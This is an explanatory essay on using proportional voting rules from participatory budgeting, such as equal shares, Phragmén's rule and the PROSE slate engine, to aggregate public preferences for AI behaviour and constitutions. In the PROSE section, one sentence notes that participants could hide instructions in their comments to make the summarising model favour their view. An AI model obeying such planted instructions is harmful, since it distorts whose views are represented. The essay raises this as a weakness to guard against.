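The process ends when everyone is represented. Like equal shares, it divides the budget equally among participants. But a voter under equal shares can contribute to several projects, whereas a participant here uses their whole portion on one statement and then takes no further part.

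### Nine people against one

If the model answers every query perfectly, the slate satisfies cost-balanced justified representation (cBJR). To check this, match each participant $i$ to one statement $\omega(i)$ on the slate, so that the number of people matched to each statement is in proportion to its length. The slate passes if some such matching leaves no group $S$ with a good complaint. A group has one if there is a statement $\alpha$ and a level of agreement $\theta$ such that

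$$|S|\ge\left\lceil \frac{c(\alpha)\,n}{B} \right\rceil,\qquad u_i(\alpha)\ge\theta\quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\omega(i))<\theta\quad\text{for every } i \text{ in } S.$$

Here $u_i$ is participant $i$'s agreement with a statement. The condition means that the group's share of the budget could cover a statement that every member agrees with at a level none of them reaches with their own statement. As with the justified representation guarantees for budget votes, the group's complaint fails if even one member already reaches that level.

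Boehmer and colleagues explain the need for the matching with an example of ten people, nine of whom hold one opinion while the tenth holds the opposite. The slate is limited to 100 words, and ten words are enough to state either opinion in a way its supporters fully agree with. A slate with one ten-word statement for each side would therefore satisfy everyone, but a reader would think opinion was evenly divided. Under cBJR, each person controls ten words, so a ten-word statement can represent only one person. The nine are entitled to 90 words and the tenth to ten.

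Readers can thus tell how common an opinion is from the length of the text about it. This can be wasteful, because if ten words are enough to state the opinion, the nine people who share it can only use their other 80 words to repeat or elaborate. Writing "nine out of ten" would convey the same fact in fewer words, but someone would first have to sort people by opinion, whereas this method needs no categories in advance.

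### What happens when the model is wrong

Real models make mistakes, so Boehmer and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee that allows for four kinds of error:

- The model may misjudge a person's agreement by up to $\varepsilon$ levels.
- A statement it writes may attract only a fraction $\gamma$ of the supporters that the best statement would.
- People may agree with that statement up to $\delta$ levels less than the query asked for.
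- The model may consider only statements up to a fraction $\mu$ of the permitted length. (GPT-4o, the model they used, often wrote less than it was allowed to.)

With these errors, a group may have to be $1/(\gamma\mu)$ times as large to have a claim, and the claim counts only if every member would gain more than $2\varepsilon+\delta$ levels. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 1, $\delta$ is 0, and $\gamma$ and $\mu$ are both 0.8, a statement that normally needs ten supporters is guaranteed only to a group of at least 16, and only if every member places it more than two levels above their current statement.

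Even this requires a slower version of the algorithm, which tries every possible length and also requests statements at higher levels of agreement than it currently needs. A faster version works if predictions are perfect, but a small prediction error can leave everyone with a statement they rate at the lowest level. No method can improve on the $2\varepsilon+\delta$ in the worst case, and the group size can be improved only slightly. In simulations with 60 artificial participants, the slates were much fairer than the worst case allows.

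The guarantee is hard for a developer to apply because $\varepsilon$ is the largest error rather than the average. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the views of 100 Americans about abortion. Each person had rated five statements on a seven-point scale, and the model predicted each rating from the person's other answers. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average, and when two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87% of the time. Those results are good for a tool that summarises opinions, but if even one prediction is off by three points, the formula allows a shortfall of six, the full width of the scale, and the guarantee then rules nothing out. Support for using the method on real comments therefore comes more from tests than from the proof.

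### Tests of PROSE

Boehmer and colleagues built a working version with GPT-4o, called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), and tested it on four sets of texts. Three sets contained 80 drug reviews each, two about a birth control medication and one about an obesity medication. One of the birth control sets had equal numbers of every rating from 1 to 10, and the other had only very low, middling and very high ratings. The researchers gave PROSE the text of the reviews but not the ratings. The fourth set came from a public consultation on Polis about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, and covered 41 participants. The word limit was 160 for each set of drug reviews (two words per person) and 164 for Bowling Green (four words per person).

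The paper compares PROSE with four simpler methods. "Five statements" is a version of PROSE that ignores length and picks five statements, as the original method did. "Clusters" groups similar texts and gives each group a statement in proportion to its size. "One prompt" gives the model all the texts and asks for a proportional slate. "Topic only" asks for the same slate without providing any of the texts.

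The table shows how well people's matched statements represented them on average, on a scale from 1 to 6. The brackets show the percentage of 100 tested alternative statements that gave some group a valid complaint under cBJR.

| Method | Birth control, all ratings | Birth control, selected ratings | Obesity | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
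| Five statements | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| Clusters | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| One prompt | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
| Topic only | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE came first on both measures in all four sets, and 14 of its 16 leads in average score were statistically significant. The two exceptions were both in the obesity set, where a model that had read no reviews did nearly as well. PROSE helped the worst-represented people most. A quarter of participants typically scored about 2 or lower with the other methods, compared with about 3 or lower with PROSE. Limiting the total length worked better than fixing the number of statements. The five-statement slates were two to three times as long as PROSE's, yet they left some people with a statement that hardly fitted them.

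No participant rated any of these slates. GPT-4o produced the scores too, using a slower prompt that made it reason before answering. Boehmer and colleagues note that these scores correlate only weakly with the predictions PROSE relies on, and they take this as a sign that the test was independent. But both are supposed to measure the same people's opinions, so the weak correlation also suggests that at least one of them is a poor measure.

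A newer model would probably predict better, but participants could still manipulate it. Their comments go straight into the model's prompt, so someone could hide instructions in a comment telling the model to favour their view, which a voter in a city election can't do.

### Five statements about chatbots

The earlier pilot by Fish and colleagues did ask people what they thought of the slate, and it was about AI. OpenAI funded it through its grant programme for democratic inputs. In November 2023, 100 Americans, chosen to reflect the population by age, gender and race, wrote about how far a chatbot should adapt to its user and what rules should limit this. GPT-4 turned their answers into five statements, each meant to represent 20 people. Every statement names a "most important rule":

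- Give users control over how much the chatbot personalises and what data it gets.
- Let users choose whether it remembers their data.
- Put privacy and data security first.
- Avoid false or misleading information.
- Emphasise privacy, and require consent before collecting data.

A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 of them to each statement as well as possible. The matched statement captured the views of 75 people "perfectly" and another 18 "mostly". This is encouraging, but broad rules about privacy are easy to agree with, so a method could score high without being very good.

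Four of the five statements are about privacy or user control, which surprised the researchers. They checked the original answers and found that 72 of the 100 participants had mentioned at least one of those themes, so four statements is close to the proportional share of 3.6. The slate is also repetitive, like the 90 words in the example of nine people against one. The fourth statement on these themes would tell a developer little about what else people cared about. The statements also conflict about which rule matters most, so the slate describes people's priorities but doesn't resolve which should come first.

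A developer can seek proportional representation without having a model write anything. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, start with comments people have written and a score for each, such as its civility or its support across opposing groups. They then pick the $k$ comments with the highest total score, on condition that every group of at least $n/k$ people who all approve the same comment includes someone who approves a selected comment.

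The organisers of the 2023 public constitution could have kept their group-aware consensus score and added this condition. Revel and colleagues found that adding it when selecting comments about campus protests increased the number of viewpoints represented without lowering the measures of quality. They also showed that it usually lowers the score only slightly when opinions fall into a few clusters. The condition still requires votes on the comments, and it guarantees a large group no more representation than a small group that just qualifies.

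### Prompts as rounds of a vote

Developers collect far more choices between answers than written comments. *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) proposes combining these choices proportionally. Each prompt becomes one round of a long vote, and the rule tracks how often each rater has got an answer they approve of. Raters who have got fewer such answers have more influence over which answer is chosen for the next prompt.

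In Peters's example, 60% of raters strongly dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them. If a rule settles each prompt separately, the majority wins every time, and all the resulting training labels are against emojis. Conitzer and colleagues suggest having several people rank the same answers, but this doesn't change the result, because their method also combines the rankings one prompt at a time.

Phragmén's sequential rule funds a project as soon as its supporters have saved enough, and it can decide prompts the same way. Suppose six of ten raters oppose emojis and four favour them. Each rater receives one credit a minute, and deciding a prompt costs 12 credits. The first side whose members together have 12 credits decides the prompt, their accounts return to zero, and the rule moves on to the next prompt.

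| Prompt | Minute when the six can pay | Minute when the four can pay | Winning answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | No emojis |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Emojis |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | No emojis |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | No emojis (by a tie-break) |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | Emojis |

After five prompts all the accounts are empty and the pattern repeats, so the minority wins exactly 40% of the time.

Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, prove a general version of this. If 30% of voters agree in every round, at least 30% of the decisions, rounded down, will please at least one of them. That person can change from round to round, so an individual member may get much less. Proportional Approval Voting offers a stronger guarantee. It counts a voter's first win as 1, their second as 1/2, their third as 1/3 and so on. It then chooses the set of decisions with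 the highest total. The method requires all the ballots in advance, which is a problem for a committee that meets every month but not for a developer who has finished collecting feedback.

Proportional labels may not lead to a proportional model, however. Suppose a reward model learns from the emoji labels and can't tell which prompts should have emojis. It will score answers so that the one without emojis has a 60% chance of being preferred. A language model that follows those odds uses emojis 40% of the time. But training can magnify such gaps, as in the earlier bypass example. If developers multiply the rewards by five, the share of answers with emojis falls to

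$$\frac{0.4^5}{0.4^5+0.6^5}\approx 12\%.$$

A reward model trained on every rater's separate choices, without any proportional rule, would learn the same 60:40 odds. So in this simple case, the minority loses most of its share in a later step that the voting rule doesn't govern. Peters anticipates the general problem and suggests testing whether proportionality is lost when developers fit the reward model or train the language model on it.

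Another difficulty is that raters' choices depend on judgments of fact as well as taste. If 40% of raters prefer an answer with a mistake in it, the mistake should not appear in 40% of answers. Apple's 2025 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, found that human graders differed on about 20 to 30% of the preference data, usually on prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure. A proportional rule makes sense for the subjective prompts, but on a difficult prompt either the minority or the majority may be wrong. A developer would have to separate the two kinds of prompt before applying the rule.

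The rule may not be usable with the data, because it requires identifying the same rater across prompts, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that feedback data sets don't reliably include rater identities. Even with identities, each person usually judges only a small number of prompts, so somebody would have to predict their judgments on the rest.

### Votes by models of 197 countries

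Chandak and colleagues tried proportional rules on data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Each person had answered only 13 questions on average, too few to predict their other choices accurately, so the researchers trained one model for each of 197 countries and used the models as voters. In each of 100 rounds, every model approved its top-ranked option out of 100.

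The comparison was a single model trained on 100 answers from every country. It made the same decision as a plain count of approvals in 84% of rounds. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly, and the countries in the bottom quarter did better under them.

The researchers picked options on which the countries disagreed, because the models' preferences mostly matched when the options were random. The result therefore applies to cases of conflict and doesn't show how common conflict is. Treating each country as one voter also hides any minority within it.

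They found something similar on real ballots from American elections, which put dozens of offices and yes-or-no questions to the same voters. In 169 sets of ballots from Colorado and 41 from Shasta County, California, proportional rules again produced a more equal result than majority voting. Proportional Approval Voting did so with almost no loss in the average number of decisions voters agreed with. These ballots are better evidence than the Moral Machine that proportional rules can make results more equal with little loss in average agreement, though a county can't give an office to a losing candidate for the sake of proportionality.

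Nobody seems to have trained a language model on labels from a rule that follows raters across prompts, as Peters proposes. Related work takes other approaches. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that pooled comparisons, which amount to something like a Borda count, often go against the majority. It develops a framework for alignment in proportion to the population, drawing on the theory of budget voting. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) tests a way to keep conflicting preferences separate while training a reward model. Its 60 simulated raters, in three equal groups that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. Because the researchers built the groups into the data, the test can't show whether real raters fall into such distinct groups.

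### Comparing different aims in impact space

Instead of proportionality, a developer might aim for the highest total benefit or a guarantee that nobody does badly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare such aims on the same data.

They describe each answer by a list of features and assume that a person's benefit from it is a weighted sum of them. Person $n$'s weights are $\theta_n$. For a choice $z$ between two answers, let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between their features. A model with weights $\theta$ picks the first answer with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The model's impact is

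$$\psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big],$$

which measures how far its choices push each feature up or down, compared with tossing a coin. The benefit to person $n$ is then just $\theta_n\cdot\psi$. The possible impacts form a convex shape called impact space, and each social aim amounts to choosing a point in it. Limits such as "nobody may lose more than this" cut off part of the shape, and standard methods can find the best point in what remains.

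The emoji dispute has only one feature, so impact space is a line from "never" to "always". Suppose each of the four fans gains $x$ times as much from an emoji as each of the six opponents loses.

| Aim | Answers with emojis |
|---|---|
| Highest total benefit, if $x$ is below 1.5 | 0% |
| Highest total benefit, if $x$ is above 1.5 | 100% |
| Follow a randomly chosen rater each time | 40% |
| Leave nobody worse off than a coin toss would | 50% |

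With more features there is more room for compromise, because a model can please one group on conciseness and another on tone.

One model can reproduce, on average, the results of following a random rater, without a separate model for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that pooled comparisons lead to the same average result, provided that people later use the model on the same mix of prompts and the model follows the odds it learned. Raters can't gain by lying under the random method, but in the worst case the method can lose almost all the available benefit. This happens when a few people care enormously about something that most people mildly oppose.

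The researchers calculated the results for real choices in four domains: who should get a donated kidney, where a charity should send food, the Moral Machine's dilemmas, and which of two chatbot answers is better. The chatbot data covered 2,387 people. Maximising total benefit, pooling comparisons and following a random rater each left some of them worse off than a coin toss. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of benefit prevented this but lowered the average benefit, and a higher minimum lowered it further. Most of that drop came from accommodating a small number of people whose preferences could be met only by greatly reducing the benefit to everybody else.

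In the kidney and food data, people mostly had the same preferences but differed in how strongly they held them. In the Moral Machine and chatbot data, they wanted opposite things. An AI developer therefore has more reason than a food charity to worry about which rule it uses to combine preferences.

These are calculations about simplified models, and nobody trained a chatbot to match them. The researchers reduced each chatbot answer to 15 features and acknowledge that this may leave out things people care about. The estimates of strength deserve particular caution because they come from how consistently a person's choices follow the features, so a decisive rater looks like someone with a lot at stake and a hesitant one looks indifferent. The total-benefit rule relies heavily on differences in estimated strength, as the jump from 0% to 100% in the emoji table shows.

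### Would a proportional model contradict itself?

A city can build a playground for one group and plant trees for another without conflict, but instructions for a chatbot often conflict. Suppose 60% of people want it to refuse to recommend a political party and 40% want it to give a recommendation when asked. A rule that applied each side's preference to its share of the prompts would have the chatbot advise some users and refuse others, for no reason that either group could see. Both sides might prefer losing outright to this mix, which neither asked for.

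Peters mentions a related problem with letting several language models write a text together by voting on each word or fragment. If one model has instructions to use as many emojis as possible but loses the first few hundred votes, it may stop voting for them because adding one to a text without emojis would look inconsistent. The minority then loses its share because of a preference for consistency that the voting rule doesn't account for.

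A fixed policy can be proportional in some cases. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) study rules that rank options by the same weighted sum of features every time. They require that a group with a share $a_i$ of the population agree with the ranking on at least that share of pairs of options. Averaging everyone's weights can fail completely. If 60% of people have certain weights and 40% have the exact opposite, the average gives the same ranking as the majority's weights, so the minority disagrees with every decision.

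Their alternative, the angular mean, treats each person's weights $\theta_i$ as a direction and finds the direction $\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i a_i\,\angle(\theta,\theta_i)^2.$$

The angular mean provably gives every group its share in the long run, under an idealised assumption about how the features vary. For example, suppose 60% of people care only about conciseness and 40% only about good sources. The two groups' preference directions are 90° apart, and the angular mean lies 36° from the majority's and 54° from the minority's. On average, the majority agrees with 80% of its decisions and the minority with 70%.

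The method is much less attractive when two groups want exactly opposite things. The 60% and the 40% are then 180° apart, and the angular mean lies 72° from the majority, so it must give most of its weight to a feature that neither group mentioned. In the emoji dispute, it might rank answers mainly by length and only slightly by whether they avoid emojis. The majority would agree with 60% of the decisions and the minority with 40%, as required, but largely by accident.

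On three real data sets, Baharav and colleagues found that every rule they tried gave each group its share, because people's preferences were similar enough. The angular mean did substantially better than plain averaging only after they selected voters who disagreed more. A rule that could adjust its ranking from one batch of options to the next did better still, so requiring a consistent policy reduces performance.

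Slates avoid the problem differently, because a slate can contain contradictory statements without anyone having to follow them all. Boehmer and colleagues intend their method to inform decisions, not to automate them. A developer who read that 60% of the slate opposed party recommendations and 40% favoured them could still write one clear policy, such as having the chatbot refuse to pick a party but offer to compare each party's plans with what the user cares about. Some people on both sides might accept that policy, which a rule for choosing between the two original instructions could not have produced.

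The proportional guarantee covers only the slate, though, so a developer that keeps the final say could still write whatever it had planned.

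## Which findings carry over from city budgets to AI

Researchers who apply proportional rules to statements and prompts defend them with proofs and with tests on AI data, not with evidence from cities. Whether the city evidence adds anything depends on this argument:

1. Choosing how an AI system behaves is a collective choice among options.
2. The options resemble budget projects in the respects that a counting rule depends on.
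3. A good result means the same thing in both cases.
4. So rules that do well on budget records deserve a trial for AI.

Nobody appears to have tested the conclusion directly. Most research that combines budget votes with AI applies AI to budgeting, rather than applying findings from budgeting to AI. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* and *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* used language models to choose projects or predict votes, and Thach and colleagues used one to write counting rules for cities. Studies of counting rules for AI, such as the one by Wojtowicz and colleagues, use data other than budget votes.

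A direct test would count the same ballots about AI under several rules, as researchers have done with Polish budget ballots, and check whether the rules that do best in cities also do best for AI. Suitable data may already exist. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied the preferences of 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries.

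### Is AI behaviour a collective choice?

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) makes the most systematic case for the first premise. It goes through the development of an AI system step by step and matches each decision to a problem that voting theorists already study.

| Step | What people would choose | Matching problem |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a use of AI | Tests the system must pass, and the pass marks | Multi-winner voting for the tests, medians for the marks |
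| Collecting data | The mix of types of data, and types to exclude | Dividing a whole into shares |
| Labelling data | A label for each item | Voting to find the truth, or keeping a spread of labels |
| Designing the model | One design out of several | Electing a single winner |
| Writing a constitution | A set of principles | Multi-winner voting |
| Running the system | Information sources and principles to apply | Dividing into shares, and choosing principles in advance |

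Multi-winner voting means choosing a fixed number of options, which is the same as a budget vote where every project costs the same. Of the AI decisions, only choosing principles and choosing tests take this form. Choosing a data mix resembles a rarer kind of budget vote, in which a city can fund any fraction of a project. A single model design can't be divided, so a proportional rule is of little use in choosing one. The comparison therefore supports the first premise for many decisions, but supports borrowing budget rules for only a few.

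Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't propose or test specific procedures, or settle who should have a say. They think groups that an AI system affects more may deserve more weight, whereas equal shares gives everyone the same weight. They also know of no good way yet for people without technical training to take part in the more technical decisions, but suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent them.

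Another objection to the first premise is that much AI behaviour doesn't have to be the same for everyone. A neighbourhood has to share its park, but a chatbot could use emojis with people who like them and leave them out for the rest. OpenAI invests in personalisation for this reason and has raised the possibility of several sets of defaults. A collective choice is still needed for the defaults, which many users never change, and for behaviour that affects other people, such as helping someone write a defamatory article.

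### Principles that conflict

Unlike two city projects, two principles can both win a vote and then call for opposite answers to the same question. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue that a list of principles isn't yet a decision rule, because it doesn't settle which principle prevails when they conflict.

Language models extracted principles from three sets of human choices between answers, then applied the same principles in two ways. In the first, a model read the whole list and picked the better answer. In the second, a model judged which answer each principle favoured, and the answer favoured by more principles won. The two methods picked the same answer only 73% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Discarding weak principles and rewriting vague ones raised this to 78%.

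A proportional list of principles can still produce one-sided behaviour. Suppose 60% of people want short answers and 40% want thorough ones, and the method of equal shares gives the first group six principles and the second group four. If the model follows the majority of its principles, it will give the short answer whenever the two sides conflict, even though the minority chose 40% of the constitution. A model that weighs the principles differently might treat the minority better, but the vote doesn't determine how the model weighs them.

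Budget rules also assume that a voter's benefit from a list is the sum of the benefits from its parts. Bell and colleagues found evidence against this. When 51 people compared two whole constitutions, 41 personally preferred the one based on people's stated reasons and values. Another 50 people rated single principles from both constitutions and showed no significant preference for either set. Factual accuracy was the most common reason for choosing a whole constitution, but the accuracy principle came only tenth out of 20 when people rated principles one at a time. People may notice the importance of accuracy mainly when a constitution leaves it out.

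The study was small, and average agreement with single principles was about 4.4 to 4.6 out of five, which left little room for differences to show. Still, a developer could easily guard against the problem by using a rule to draft two or three complete constitutions and having people vote on them.

### What is scarce in a constitution?

A proportional rule has to divide a limited resource. In a city that resource is money, but an AI developer has to choose one. The 2023 public constitution limited the number of ideas, and PROSE limited the number of words. Neither limit is as firm as a budget, since a developer can easily add another page.

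Answer length is a more natural limit, because criteria have to share the space in an answer roughly as projects have to share a budget. In OpenAI's CoVal data, prompts had an average of 15.4 criteria each, and Hitzig and colleagues point out that an answer meeting all of them would be too long.

Budget rules are unnecessary if nothing is scarce, because a developer can accept every principle that enough people support. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study this kind of choice, in which any number of options can pass, from none to all, in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* They prove that a fixed approval threshold is the only kind of rule that evaluates each option independently of the others, treats voters equally, treats options equally if every voter values them the same, and never penalises an option for gaining an approval.

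However, decisions are scarce when two principles conflict, because only one principle can determine the answer. This favours Peters's proposal to share out decisions across prompts over any method that shares out places on a list. It also suggests that ballots about AI should make people weigh conflicting principles, as a knapsack ballot makes residents weigh costs. In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, participants judged behaviours without weighing one principle against another. For instance, they could favour allowing erotica without considering children's safety.

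### Options that people oppose

Most budget ballots don't show whether someone who doesn't tick a project is indifferent to it or hates it. Residents of a large Warsaw housing estate once protested against a playground that had won a budget vote. Madrid lets people vote against projects, and so did one budget vote in Sopot, which ranked projects by votes for minus votes against. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues, 2026) mentions these cases and shows that subtracting votes against doesn't produce a fair result.

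In their main example, 100 voters choose ten winners from 27 candidates. Here the candidates could be principles for a chatbot.

| Voters | 10 principles of type A | 7 of type B | 10 of type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | neutral | approve | approve |
| 40 | approve | disapprove | neutral |

If only approvals count and ties are broken alphabetically, all seven B principles win, along with three of type C. The 40 voters get every principle they oppose and none they approve. If the rule subtracts disapprovals, each B principle's score falls to 20 and all ten C principles win. The 40 voters then get none of the principles they oppose, but still none they approve.

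How many A principles the 40 deserve depends on whether keeping B out counts as a benefit. In what the paper calls the symmetric model, a voter gains as much from blocking a disliked option as from electing a liked one. The 40 have therefore used some of their influence to block B, and may get fewer than four A principles. In the asymmetric model, they are still entitled to four. Opposition to an option imposes a "virtual tax", which means its supporters must use more of their influence to elect it, but the opponents keep their own claim to representation. Versions of equal shares and Phragmén's rule can satisfy fairness conditions designed for the asymmetric model.

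For AI, the asymmetric model seems better when people object to being harmed. A religious minority shouldn't have to give up its say on privacy to stop a chatbot from mocking its faith. The symmetric model makes more sense for matters of taste, such as jokes. But under that model, voters can waste influence on blocking options that had no chance of winning, so someone could use up a minority's influence by padding the list with offensive statements.

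Another approach is to let groups block options before anyone chooses among the rest. Under the basic rule that Dong and colleagues propose, a group can block an option if every member disapproves of it and the group is large enough for how badly they all rank it. If $S$ is the group, $n$ the number of voters and $\mu$ the share of all options that every member prefers to this one, the group must satisfy

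$$\mu>1-\frac{|S|}{n}.$$

When a prompt has four possible answers, a group that ranks one of them last prefers three quarters of the options to it, so the group must include more than a quarter of the voters.

The test used 319 CoVal prompts for which participants had ranked four answers and could mark any as unacceptable. A simple majority rule accepted at least one answer that a minority could have blocked in 50 cases. In 52 cases, the veto rule alone accepted an answer that fewer than half of the participants approved. A combined rule avoided both faults by comparing the size of the objecting group with the number of people who approve the answer, instead of with all voters. Under this rule, a group that ranks one of four answers last needs just over a fifth of the voters to block it if everybody else approves it.

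This kind of veto still does little for very small groups. In the earlier example of a service that describes pictures, 10 blind people out of 100 strongly opposed a restriction. With only two options, they would need more than half the votes to block it under the basic rule and more than a third under the combined one.

### Near-duplicates

A second wording of the same principle takes up a place on the list and adds almost nothing, whereas a city that pays for a second, similar playground gives children another place to play. Duplicate wordings can also change which principles win, as the paraphrases in the bypass example changed which answer won.

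Suppose 100 people choose five principles. Forty of them approve four different wordings of a privacy principle, and 36 of those 40 also approve a principle against flattery. The other 60 form three groups of 20, and each group approves one principle of its own.

| Principle | Approvals | Greedy rule | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (four wordings) | 40 each | all four | two |
| Against flattery | 36 | yes | no |
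| Three others | 20 each | none | all three |

Under the greedy rule, the duplicates help shut out 60 people. Under equal shares, the privacy supporters use up their whole share on two versions of one idea and lose the principle against flattery, but nobody else is harmed. Somebody therefore still has to merge duplicates before the vote, even under equal shares.

Merging similar principles affects how much influence each person has. Bell and colleagues used software to group similar principles and a language model to summarise each group, so influence depended partly on how similar two sentences had to be to count as one. Their method for people's general values is also designed to keep each substantial group of views represented.

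Organisers may also rewrite the winning entries after a vote. *C3AI* (2025) left the finished 2023 public constitution out of its final collection of principles because researchers had created it by modifying participants' statements. It instead used the statements participants had most agreed and disagreed with. A developer could avoid this problem by merging statements before the vote, so that participants vote on the final wording.

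### Effects that are hard to predict

People voting for a playground know roughly what they will get, even if the city's estimate is wrong, but it is much harder to know what a principle will do. Clifford and colleagues had several language models apply identical principles to the same pairs of answers. When two models both labelled a principle relevant, they agreed about which answer it favoured 73% of the time. The same model agreed with itself 81% of the time. People who vote for a principle may therefore get different behaviour when the developer releases a new model.

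Bell and colleagues trained two copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, each on one of the two constitutions from their survey. The copies scored almost the same on standard tests of general knowledge (62.4% and 62.1%) and social bias. But the choice of constitution mattered a lot on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, where the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of one model's answers and 37% of the other's.

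A budget vote also settles only the projects on the ballot. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to extend people's judgements to new prompts, new answers and people nobody asked, and that the trained language model's behaviour is what finally matters. A developer could train a small model on each draft constitution and show voters its answers before they decide. This would take more work than estimating the cost of a playground, but voters would be judging something much closer to what they will get.

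### Preferences or evidence?

The third premise is that a good result means the same thing for AI as for a city. Research on proportionality usually treats votes as preferences, but votes can also be evidence about which projects are best. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, get only brief descriptions of the projects and can't be sure which will work. In *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting*, Han, Ivaniuk and colleagues (2026) use this case to study how well budget rules find the best projects when voters share an aim but have imperfect information.

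In their model, each project has a hidden quality, and each voter independently forms a good or bad impression of it. Better projects are more likely to make a good impression. If all projects cost the same and people vote according to their impressions, the greedy rule, Phragmén's rule and completed equal shares all become almost certain to find the best set as the number of voters grows. With unequal costs they can fail even with unlimited voters. If the most expensive project costs $\alpha$ times as much as the cheapest, no rule can guarantee more than

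$$\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha-1}$$

of the best possible total quality. For $\alpha=3$, that is 60%. In simulations the rules did much better than this worst case, and equal shares with a greedy completion step did best of all.

Principles that each take one place on a list are like projects with equal costs, so the encouraging result for such projects seems to apply to them. If it does, choosing between the two views of voting is less urgent, because the method of equal shares finds the best set when people disagree only because their information is imperfect, and it protects minorities when they disagree about values.

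The result depends on voters making independent mistakes and judging good options more favorably than bad ones. On a single yes-or-no question, a majority of 101 independent voters is right about 98% of the time if each has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance. People who have read the same false story don't make independent mistakes, so polling more of them won't help. Questions of fact, such as whether a medicine is safe, should therefore go to people with relevant knowledge, but the public can decide how cautious a chatbot should be about medicines.

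Han and colleagues also find that strategic voters in this model rarely have a reason to vote honestly by simply reporting their own impression, even though everybody wants the same result. A voter may do better by considering what they could infer from other people's votes if their own vote decided the result.

Many questions about AI mix values with facts. Whether a chatbot should discourage a risky diet depends on how dangerous the diet is and on how much one values letting adults decide for themselves. AI researchers often don't separate the two or define what they want to measure. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found that 79% of the papers it examined neither defined nor described "values", although 90% treated values as measurable. Without a definition, nobody can check whether a "good result" means the same thing for an AI system as for a city.

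### What should not go to a vote

A proportional rule protects groups according to their size, whereas a right is supposed to protect a person however few others share their position. In one of OpenAI's CoVal prompts, an imaginary manager wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. Participants gave a negative average rating to the criterion that the answer should help as long as the advice stayed within the law, but a positive average wouldn't have made it acceptable to help with discrimination. Cities keep illegal projects off the ballot, and AI developers should likewise exclude proposals that violate basic rights.

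Somebody still has to decide what counts as a right. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that many of the principles in Anthropic's constitution drew on documents like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Using an existing document limits a company's freedom to invent its own list, but broad rights such as free expression and privacy can conflict, and then they still need interpretation.

Some of Wojtowicz and colleagues' rules limit how much any person or group may lose. This limit is not a full substitute, because it measures harm by people's preferences. It can miss the harm to someone who has got used to unfair treatment, and it treats someone who hates other people's freedom as harmed when those people use it.

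The opposite danger is that a company calls everything important a matter of rights or safety and lets the public vote only on tone. Bachmann and colleagues propose that a democratic body, such as a council that deliberates with expert advice, should decide how much weight each group gets. The same body could decide what stays off the ballot. Participants should also be able to appeal, as people can when a Polish city refuses their proposals.

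### How well each kind of finding survives

Mathematical properties of the rules carry over best, because the proofs don't depend on whether people are voting on city projects or AI principles. Equal shares still protects groups that agree, and voters can still free-ride on popular options. These results apply as long as several options can win together, their benefits add up and the number of places is limited. If principles conflict or people strongly oppose them, a developer needs one of the modified rules or a different kind of vote.

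Results from recounts need more care because many of them depend on project costs. If every principle takes one place, cost utility and score utility are the same, and so are the two greedy rules. No single principle can take up all the places, so the problem in Helenka can't arise. But equal shares also loses the advantage it got in Polish cities from favouring cheap projects, so a developer who gives every principle one place should probably expect a smaller gain than the headline figures for Warsaw suggest. Under a word limit, longer principles would use more of the limit, just as expensive projects use more of a budget, which would again raise the question of whether they are worth more.

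Voters' habits probably carry over in part. Dividing points takes longer than ticking options, whatever the subject, and people who favour projects near the top of a long ballot may well favour statements near the top of a long list. Patterns of agreement are much less likely to carry over, and they strongly affect how far two rules differ. Residents with opposing politics may want the same junction made safer, but the chatbot users whom Wojtowicz and colleagues studied often wanted opposite things. If disagreements about AI are sharper, the choice of rule could matter more than it does in cities, even without differences in price.

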